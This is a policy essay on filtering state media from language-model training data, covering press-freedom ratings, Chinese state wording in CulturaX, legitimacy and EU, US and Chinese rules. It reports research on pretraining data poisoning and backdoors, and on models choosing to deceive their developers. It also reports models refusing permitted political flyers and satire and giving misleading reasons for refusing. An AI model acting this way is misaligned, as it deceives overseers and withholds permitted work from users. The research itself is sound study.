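A developer might prefer to have a language model judge outlets and texts, since it can read far more than any team of people. The best evidence on how models judge press freedom is about countries. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* asked six models RSF's survey questions, and all six rated most countries as less free than RSF did.

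| Model | Average difference from RSF, in points | Countries rated below RSF's score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −16.8 | 97% |
| Gemini | −16.8 | 96% |
| Falcon | −16.6 | 89% |
| Qwen | −16.0 | 93% |
| Mistral | −11.9 | 87% |
| DeepSeek | −5.6 | 71% |

Differences of this size would greatly change which sources a filter excludes. A country with 65 points from RSF would typically get about 48 from ChatGPT, so a filter with a cut-off of 50 would exclude its newspapers if it used ChatGPT's scores.

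The models' ratings also fell further below RSF's for freer countries, by about 2.5 more points for every 10 extra points in RSF's index. A small part of this could come from chance errors in RSF's scores, because a country that RSF had overrated would look underrated by the models. With the invented errors from the first section, this would account for about 0.6 of the 2.5 points.

The researchers suggest that the pattern comes from the training data. Journalists in free countries report constantly on threats to the press, while censors elsewhere suppress such reports, so the data contain more complaints about Norway than its situation warrants and fewer about Eritrea. The study didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, censorship distorts a model's judgement much as it distorts NewsGuard's, because it removes evidence against the censor.

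Most of the models also favoured the country where their developer is based. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated China nearly 20 points higher than RSF did. ChatGPT and Gemini, both American, rated the United States about 8 and 10 points higher, respectively, than their ratings of other countries would predict. A developer that used its own model to label foreign propaganda would therefore risk being most lenient with its own government.

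The only benchmark for these results is RSF's experts, who may be wrong about some countries. The researchers did not systematically vary the wording of their questions, and the six models are now well behind the best available.

Newer models may also do better when they have a specific claim to check. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with two NewsGuard researchers, that used 30 questions based on false stories China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though NPR was more cautious about the AI summaries in some search engines. But a propaganda filter would also have to recognise a state's influence on accurate stories, which is harder than recognising false ones.

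A model that labels articles also needs a definition of propaganda, and people have to supply it. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes a test in Estonia that covered 14 themes of Russian influence operations, from the status of Crimea to the history of NATO. The researchers asked models neutral, slanted and deliberately provocative questions in English, Estonian and Russian, and a separate AI model graded the answers. They had calibrated the grader to agree with Propastop, a volunteer group that works to defend Estonia against propaganda. If a curation team had a model grade web pages in the same way, the model would apply the volunteers' opinion of what counts as propaganda to millions of articles they had never read.

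## What state media does to a model, and what removing it would do

Filtering out state media is worth doing only if the text affects a model's answers and removing it would improve them. There is fairly strong evidence that the text affects answers, but hardly anyone has tested what removing it does.

Much of the evidence comes from the research on scripted Chinese news that CSMaP summarised. Waight and colleagues published the research in *Nature* in May 2026. Five of its six studies are about China, and the other compares 37 other countries.

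### Scripted news on the Chinese web

The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party gives newspapers scripts for some articles, and both party and commercial papers print them. Some of the same researchers had already identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this text "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda" because people also use the word "propaganda" to attack media they dislike.

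The first study searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese pages of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. It compared texts by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two texts share no runs of five words and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. A page counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or higher. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that 85.6% of them involved copying, and the other thought that 94.8% did.

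About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher for political subjects, reaching 24% for pages that mention a plenum of the party's Central Committee, while the rate for pages about football or the weather was close to the average. When a model is trained on this collection, the state's wording will therefore appear in far more than 1.64% of the pages it learns from about Chinese politics.

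Most of the matched pages shared one section with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many combined several items on one page. Waight and colleagues think that the state's set phrases have mostly spread across the Chinese web without anyone sending out a script. A filter that removed all 3.1 million pages would therefore remove much text that no official wrote.

### Only 12% on known sites

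Only 12.2% of the matched pages came from a Chinese government website or one of 3,383 known news websites in mainland China. The ten sites with the most matches include those of Xinhua, a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as one for reading fiction. These ten account for less than 1% of the matches, so blocking them would have almost no effect.

Blocking all the known sites wouldn't achieve much more. They hold 7.64% of the Chinese pages, so a team would remove about 76,400 pages out of every million. Those would include roughly 2,000 of the 16,400 matched pages, which is a recall of 12% and a precision of less than 3%.

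The precision figure is too low, because state newspapers also publish plenty of state-directed text that doesn't match a script. The low recall is harder to dismiss. Waight and colleagues say their list may have missed some government and news sites, but those sites would need to hold three times as many matches as the listed ones to raise recall to 50%.

Any list of addresses has this weakness, whether a team compiles it from RSF's index, State Media Monitor's database or an EU regulation. A filter by country could avoid it only by removing company sites, blogs and forums as well as media outlets, which for China would mean most of the country's web.

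Russian propaganda spreads in a similar way. For *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages, trained coders marked whether each page supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of sources missed most of the pages that did, because mainstream sites carried the narratives too. Language models that read the pages did better, and the best had an F1 score of 0.73, the score a model would get with 73% precision and 73% recall. But smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for a page that supported it, so a developer who used a small, cheap model to filter billions of pages would probably delete a lot of fact-checking.

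### From memorised phrases to political answers

Companies keep their training data secret, so finding state wording in CulturaX doesn't prove that commercial models learned from it. To test whether they had, Waight and colleagues' second study took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. Depending on the model, between 3% and almost 10% of the completions nearly matched the original. The rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models had very probably seen the state's phrases in training, but memorising a phrase doesn't mean adopting its point of view.

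The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. It used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that anyone can download and retrain, and that had originally learned from very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues trained it further on one of three kinds of text:

- scripted articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, on similar subjects and from the same years
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones

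All three versions then received the same training in following English instructions. They answered 144 questions about Chinese politics, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a version that had received only the instruction training.

After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. In one example, the original model called China an autocratic country, but after 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy. The effect extended to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean, in line with how much of their writing each shares with simplified Chinese.

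The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, so a slight change of tone counts as much as a reversal. The experiment probably also exaggerates what happens in ordinary training. The last text a model trains on tends to influence it most, and Llama trained on these articles last. The scripts also made up all of the added text, compared with 1.64% of the pages in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a plausible mechanism, which seems right.

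The answers of the version trained on ordinary web pages also became more favourable to the government, even though the researchers had removed every page that matched a state article. The shift was smaller than with the scripts. Removing matched pages would therefore probably not make a model's Chinese answers as critical as they would be without the Chinese text. The remaining pages come from a censored web, and some of the people who wrote them may think better of China than people writing in English do.

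### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text shapes a model's answers in Chinese, commercial models should speak more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer originally given in Chinese to be more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

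They then tried more questions and more models, with a language model as the judge.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the bigger gap, so the problem didn't shrink as models improved. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues later replicated the results with the newest models available when the paper came out.

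The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that people had really asked. Of these, 822 came from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and all mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Neither study can separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese-language text. The developer also matters a lot. In another comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did. Filtering training data would not free a developer from a government's rules about what its model may say.

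### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study used RSF's index as researchers normally do, as one variable across many countries. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, such as Vietnamese, Turkmen or Norwegian. They asked four models 4,941 questions about those countries' leaders and institutions, in the local language and in English.

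The lower a country's press freedom score, the more often the answer in the local language was more favourable to its government than the answer in English. For the freest countries, the two answers differed little, or the local one was slightly more critical. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results. So did comparisons with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except that Claude Sonnet's pattern changed when Chinese was the comparison. The trend appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China.

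These checks make a fluke unlikely, but the result is still a correlation. Countries with low scores tend to differ from Norway in other ways too, including how much people publish online. The finding is also about whole languages, so it doesn't identify the websites responsible. It does suggest that a developer should check a model's Turkmen answers about Turkmenistan more carefully than its Norwegian answers about Norway.

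Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no study compared a large commercial model with an otherwise identical one that had never seen state media. They argue that state influence on the training data explains all six results better than anything else. This is a good argument for an effect, but it gives no estimate of how much a filter would reduce it.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab measured how much of the Pravda network's English site had reached Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find.

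DFRLab expects this material to distort future models, especially in languages other than English. It may, but the audit couldn't test that because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the network's pages existed. A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, of which 40,000 pages would be 0.002%. DFRLab also cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, but that is a different task from changing a model's general view of Ukraine.

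The audit did find that the same model had memorised older propaganda. Given the opening of a 2023 RT article containing a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have learned from them without memorising them, which this kind of test can't detect.

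Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, had no article text in Common Crawl's archive because the sites load the text with code that the crawler doesn't run.

The Pravda network is one of the few cases where blocking a list of web addresses works well. It publishes on its own domains, researchers track them, and blocking them removes no independent journalism from the training data. A developer can do this without using Russia's press freedom score.

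### Which governments models will criticise

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a different pattern. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board grouped them mainly by their laws and used Freedom House's scores as a rough check on enforcement.

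On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, respectively, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board's figures for some other models conflict. For example, the Board reports in its text that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but in a table that it refused 25% of those about Taiwan.

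The Board made all its requests in English from an Australian internet address, so nobody involved was subject to Thai or Saudi law. It says it can't tell whether the pattern comes from the training data, from later training or from deliberate restrictions. The differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter a lot, since Grok didn't refuse even though the web is full of state media. The results for Taiwan are another reason to doubt that training data is the cause. Freedom House rates Taiwan Free, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A model trained to avoid sensitive subjects might refuse such requests without having absorbed any government's propaganda.

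The models also didn't generally favour repressive governments. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They were less likely to recommend protesting against restrictive ones, but they often cited the danger to protesters as the reason. Removing state media might well not change these refusals to recommend protest.

### Removal experiments with other kinds of text

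No published experiment compares two otherwise identical models trained from scratch, one with state media and one without. Tilde removed Russian propaganda from its training data but had no unfiltered model for comparison. Experiments with other kinds of text give some idea of what to expect.

The mix of political text in training data seems to affect a model's political positions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three models with samples of their training text. Across eight issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the text correlated with those in the models' answers at 0.88. Most of the models' answers already reflected these positions before the models were trained to respond to users. But eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show how changing the text would affect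 the answers.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report a controlled experiment. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with a trace of text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model preferred a statement favouring the first company to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

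| One-sided text in the training data | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Reading the middle column from the bottom up shows the effect of removing one-sided text. Going from 0.1% to none eliminates the effect, a shift of 19 points. But removing 90% of the one-sided text barely changes the result, and removing 99% still leaves more than half of the shift. If state media works the same way, a filter has to be nearly complete to make much difference, and a list of addresses that catches 12% of the matching pages would be close to useless.

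That may be too pessimistic. In the smallest model, removing nine-tenths of the text cut the effect by about half. The web also contains plenty of criticism of governments, at least in English, but few other passages comparing Boeing with Airbus in this way.

Instruction training, which teaches a model to answer users, removed more than 85% of the effect at the highest dose (last column), although none of it was aimed at the one-sided text. That might make a filter unnecessary, but the commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested had also been through this kind of training, and their Chinese answers still favoured the government. This may be partly because state wording on Chinese politics is much more common than 0.1%.

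In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of removing and adding training text about AI. They suspected that stories about deceptive machines teach models to behave deceptively, and trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to test this. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which was about 9% of the data. The last two learned from the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option, such as deceiving its developers, in test scenarios.

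| Training data | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removal helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The difference persisted after later training. When prompted to be helpful and honest, the finished model trained with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

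For state media, this suggests that adding independent journalism could do more than removing government newspapers. The comparison is loose, though, because Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 good examples for each scenario in the first column, and no one has that much independent reporting on Turkmen politics. A developer could generate articles instead, but writing millions of them to counter a government's views would be uncomfortably close to propaganda.

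### What a model could lose

A model trained without state media might know less about what governments say. Li and colleagues found that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, and that the two take opposite positions on Crimea. A model could still learn Russia's position from other newspapers that quote it. It would have more trouble learning, for example, the Tajik government's position on a local water dispute if only the state press had reported it.

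If a team also blocked government sites, the model could lose practical information too. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules across more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that official health information influences models much as state media does. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, says that blocking domains and keywords can also remove particular facts and historical events. It adds that other developers may train on a filtered public collection without knowing what is missing.

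The model might also become worse at recognising propaganda. Nobody has tested this with state media, but two results point in that direction. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model trained on extra bad examples chose the bad option less often after later training than the ordinary model did. They suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to correct. Earlier work on toxic text, which they cite, reached a similar conclusion. A model trained without Kremlin editorials might likewise fail to recognise one as propaganda when a user pasted it in and asked for a summary. Or it might still recognise propaganda well, because independent articles describe it in detail.

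The clearest risk is to small languages. Excluding state media would remove 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and news is useful text for learning a language. To test this, the National Library of Norway and two universities trained 17 models on different mixtures of Norwegian text. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding newspapers and books tended to improve performance on 28 kinds of task, including translation and summarising, while fiction made it worse. Norway's press is free, but a model can also learn grammar and place names from a state newspaper.

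Filtering doesn't always harm a smaller language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a Llama model further trained on Romanian web text did better on every test when the text was filtered than when it wasn't. But the filter selected for quality, and a well-edited government newspaper might easily pass it. Romanian also had 6.4 billion tokens left after filtering, far more than Uyghur has before any filtering.

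Whether filtering helps may also depend on how long a model trains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered web text with the output of five common filters. Filtered text gave better results when computing power was scarce, but unfiltered text did better when the model was large enough and made enough passes over the same text. Large models performed well even when pages of random letters were added. The paper estimates that for the whole of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would pull ahead at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs use today.

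This is an argument against removing badly written text, and it applies less well to state media. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, not their political views. They also expect false statements that look just like good writing to stay harmful however large the model is. A model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Much state propaganda is of this kind, because professional journalists write it in the style of ordinary news.

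### Keeping the text but labelling it

A developer could keep state media in the training data and label each article with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The developer puts each page's web address before its text for most of the training, then leaves the addresses out at the end so that the model learns to work without them. This improved models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Users could also steer the finished model by putting a web address before a question.

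The method even worked when meaningless codes replaced the addresses, so the benefit seems to come from marking which pages belong together. A model could learn that editorials from Kestria's government daily resemble one another and differ from the *Courier*'s reporting. It might then reproduce the government's view only when someone asked for it, but nobody has tested this with state media.

The choice of label matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to do as well as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training. A label such as "from a Not Free country" is much vaguer than an address, so it may not help either. Labels can also reduce performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes tests on artificial languages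 in which models trained with labels did worse than others when the prompt was short, as many questions to chatbots are.

Like a blocklist, labelling by web address misses state wording copied onto unrelated websites. Text matching could supply a better label. An article wrongly marked as state wording would stay in the training data, so a mistake would do less harm than it does with removal.

Giving state media less weight is another compromise, but it may achieve little, because the effect faded slowly in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. Changing when the model trains on the text might work better. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training. A developer could therefore use state media early in training, when a model is mostly learning the language, and end with independent reporting. This is also untested for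 state media.

Testing it would not take an especially large amount of computing time. Each model in that experiment took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so five models of the same size would take about 100,000 hours. Five would be enough to compare unfiltered text with removal, labels, a lower weight and added journalism. The Norwegian project used 270,000 hours, on a mixture of chips, to measure the value of newspapers and books as training data.

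## Whether a private laboratory may decide

Suppose a laboratory could list the world's state-directed outlets without a mistake. It would train its model on the *Kestria Courier* but not on Kestria's government daily. The daily's editor could accept every entry on the list and still ask who gave a foreign company the right to draw it up. That question is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that affects others, which the laboratory can't establish by showing that its list is accurate.

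### Being right and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund distinguished correctness from authority by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what a neighbour should eat without having any right to choose the neighbour's dinner. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), A. John Simmons similarly argued that a state's good qualities may justify its existence, but that its right to rule a particular person needs a further basis, such as that person's consent. A decision can also be legitimate but wrong, as when a court follows fair rules and acquits a guilty defendant.

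Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, a person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following that person than by relying on their own judgement. Knowledge can then create a right to decide, but only on the subjects it covers. V-Dem's coders may well meet this test on how free Kestria's press is. Nobody has shown that they meet it on whether the state directs the *Courier*, which V-Dem never asks them, so Raz's account does not give a country score authority over a newspaper.

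In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that a state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, whatever their religion or philosophy. Officials should therefore defend their decisions on basic questions with "public reasons", which don't depend on one group's creed. "Readers should be able to tell when a government is speaking to them" is a plausible public reason, since a socialist and a conservative can both accept it. "The press ought to be liberal" is a much weaker one. But Rawls meant the requirement for judges, legislators and candidates, and he exempted universities, churches and newspapers. If a laboratory is like a newspaper, it doesn't have to give a public reason for its choice of sources.

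Legal scholars have argued about the same comparison for social media. Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) describes how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which no one elected, built rulebooks, staffs of moderators and appeals processes that resemble a legal system. Klonick argues that economic pressure helps keep such companies in check, since users who dislike a site's moderation may leave. That check works poorly on training data because people notice when a site deletes their post, but chatbot users can't see that the model was not trained on the *Courier*.

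*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a more useful standard, written for bodies such as the World Trade Organization that no electorate controls directly. Such a body should respect basic rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, keep to its own stated goals and procedures, and give outsiders enough information to check all this. A laboratory isn't a global regulator. Its filter doesn't require anyone to do anything, and the *Courier* can go on publishing, which is a reason to ask less of a laboratory than of a government. But the filter affects people who never agreed to it, which is a reason to ask more of a laboratory than of a person choosing what to read.

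### The case for the laboratory

A developer has to select text, and the selection is never neutral. Gururangan, Card and colleagues give an example in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the kind of quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not track other sensible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy. If a company openly removed state media, outsiders could at least recognise and dispute that choice.

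This answers the view that a laboratory should take the web as it comes, but it doesn't make every ground for selection acceptable. An employer who has to turn down most applicants still shouldn't turn them down by nationality. Excluding the *Courier* because of Kestria's score is uncomfortably similar, since it judges the newspaper by a group it can't leave.

Defenders can also point to editors, who have always chosen their sources. A newspaper that ignores the Kremlin's press releases does not wrong the Kremlin, and American law protects such choices. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it also treated a social media platform's selection of posts for its main feed as expression. These cases limit what a government may compel, but a legally protected choice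 can still be unfair.

The comparison with editors is weak because an editor usually knows something about the source, whereas a cut-off removes newspapers that nobody at the company has looked at. Readers also know which newspaper they have bought and can buy another. Librarians may be a closer match, because they build large collections for people with many different purposes. The American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights* says they should not exclude material because of its creators' origin, background or views. Librarians still reject books that are inaccurate or badly made, but a filter by country excludes text only because of its origin.

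A better argument is that keeping state media in the training data is also a choice. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study of Chinese state media, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers of an editorial in a government newspaper can see who published it, but when a chatbot repeats the argument in its own words, they can't tell whose interests shaped it. Stewart and his co-authors add that political and social institutions shape what people publish, and therefore what ends up in training data. A laboratory that keeps everything therefore carries a publicity department's decisions into its model.

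That seems right, and it means a developer is responsible for the result either way. But it doesn't settle which option is better. Stewart complains that readers lose sight of the source, and removing the source doesn't fix that. Labels would address the complaint more directly, if they worked. The researchers recommend that companies be more open about their training data, a milder measure than exclusion.

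The argument for an index in particular is that it limits the company's discretion. A curation team that chose which outlets to exclude one at a time could quietly exclude a newspaper that had investigated the company's chief executive. If the team commits to RSF's score and a cut-off of 50, it can't do that without publicly breaking its own rule. RSF also has no stake in the company's products.

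This restrains a company only if it fixes the index and the cut-off in advance and keeps to them when a new edition gives an awkward result. Until it commits, it can choose among three publishers, dozens of sub-scores and any number of cut-offs, and look up the result of each before deciding. Of the five obvious cut-offs in the first section's table, only one would keep India's newspapers and only one would exclude America's, so a company that wanted a particular result for either country could find an index that produced it.

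### The case against

A few companies supply the models that many people use, so one company's filter can matter far more than one editor's taste. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually does a job applicant no serious wrong, because other employers will judge differently. But if every employer uses the same flawed software, it rejects the same people everywhere.

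In the first section's example, a country whose true score is 52 had about a 34% chance of falling below an index cut-off of 50 through random error. If five laboratories made independent assessments with the same chance of error, all five would exclude the country about once in 220 cases (0.34⁵). If all five used the same index, they would all exclude it 34% of the time. A common standard makes companies easier to hold to account, but it also removes the variety that would have limited the effect of an error.

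Market concentration is a problem for antitrust law, and it makes every choice by a large laboratory suspect, including the choice to filter nothing. But it also gives a dominant company a reason to be more careful than a small one, and the industry a reason not to agree on a single exclusion list.

The people most affected by a filter also have no say in it. They include the *Courier*'s reporters, and Kestrians who will ask a chatbot about their own country. Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a share in making it, but Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A laboratory can't hold an election in Kestria, and it couldn't let Kestria's government speak for the country, since that government publishes one of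 the newspapers in dispute.

The laboratory could consult Kestrian journalists, though, and the index is a poor substitute for doing so. Some Kestrians do contribute to the score, because RSF and V-Dem both consult local experts. But they were describing the pressure on their press, and may be horrified to learn that a company used their honest answers to remove that press, possibly including their own newspapers, from its data.

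Removal from training data is also close to invisible. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Oversight Board member Nicolas Suzor discusses a related problem, the Board's finding that models more often refused to criticise repressive governments. Suzor thinks carelessness could explain much of this, but that an unexplained restriction could still amount to "censorship-by-proxy", even if nobody intended it. The models made this worse by giving confident but misleading reasons for refusing. A chatbot that knew little about the minister's property deals because a filter had removed the *Courier*'s report would be no better at explaining why.

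A company can fix most of this by publishing its list of excluded sources. Some propagandists would respond by moving to new web addresses, which is the usual objection to publication, but they already have a reason to move because governments publish sanctions that name media outlets. A company might reasonably keep the details of a detection method secret while still telling a newspaper that the paper is on the list.

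The last objection is that a numerical cutoff hides the laboratory's own judgment. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a history of how officials came to rely on statistics, Theodore Porter wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He argued that numbers appeal most to officials who are open to attack and lack the standing to defend a decision as their own. A laboratory fits that description well. It is easier to dispute "We removed Kestria's newspapers because we distrust them" than "Kestria scored 48". The score is a fact, but the laboratory, not RSF, decided that scores below 50 indicate propaganda.

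A company can still use an index under this objection, but it must present the decision to do so as its own. It could write that it had chosen RSF's score and a cutoff of 50, explain why, and admit that another cutoff would have been defensible. Readers could then argue with the company about its judgement and with RSF about its measurement.

### What governments require

The main legal texts in the EU, the United States and China do not mention democracy indices, but they are relevant to whether a developer may filter training data by source and who would find out if it did.

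| | Who must comply | What the rule asks about training data | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | A public summary of the content used | Everyone |
| United States | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Reasonable efforts to train for factual answers, and information on request | The agency |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Screening of each source before and after collection | Regulators |

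Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. The requirement applied to new models from August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

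A company that trains on content from its own crawler must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each scraped two million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

The list shows only what was included, so an exclusion appears as a gap. The absence of all of a country's newspapers is stronger evidence of a filter than the absence of one, which may be too small for the list or may have blocked the crawler. Suppose Kestria has ten newspapers big enough for the list, and each has a 30% chance of being absent for a reason other than a filter. If those reasons are independent, the chance that all ten are absent is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A researcher who found none of them could fairly suspect a filter, unless something else, such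 as a national firewall, had blocked the crawler from all ten.

A developer who starts from Common Crawl can avoid even this. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the developer gives its name, a link and, if only part of it was used, the "general approach" to selecting that part. A statement such as "We removed low-quality and unreliable sources" might be enough. Another section covers the removal of illegal content, but the Commission says that section doesn't extend to "data selection practices". The Commission also doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets.

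The *Courier*'s publisher could write to the company. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used a particular domain, but this is voluntary, and providers aren't asked to explain why. Given its purpose, the template understandably serves copyright owners better than excluded newspapers. But the Commission's notice lists the right to receive and impart information among the interests that openness should serve, and the publisher could quote that in its letter.

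Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models by then. The search took place before enforcement was due to begin, so the number may have grown since.

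**The American rules on neutrality.** President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers only models that the government buys. It tells agencies to buy models that follow two principles. The first is that models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is neutrality, which means that developers may not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

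A company that filtered by country score could defend the filter under either principle. It could say that removing state propaganda makes answers more truthful. A critic could reply that Freedom House and V-Dem hold a political view of what a good government is, as American conservatives already complain, and that the filter builds this view into the model. Under the exception, a company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgements, so a published cut-off would be much safer than a secret one.

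The detailed rules have changed several times since. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts. An agency that wants more than basic documents may ask what a company did in the main or later training that affects the accuracy of the model's answers, and what it changed to satisfy a foreign government's rules. A developer that removed RT from its training data to comply with EU sanctions might therefore have to tell an American agency. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves.

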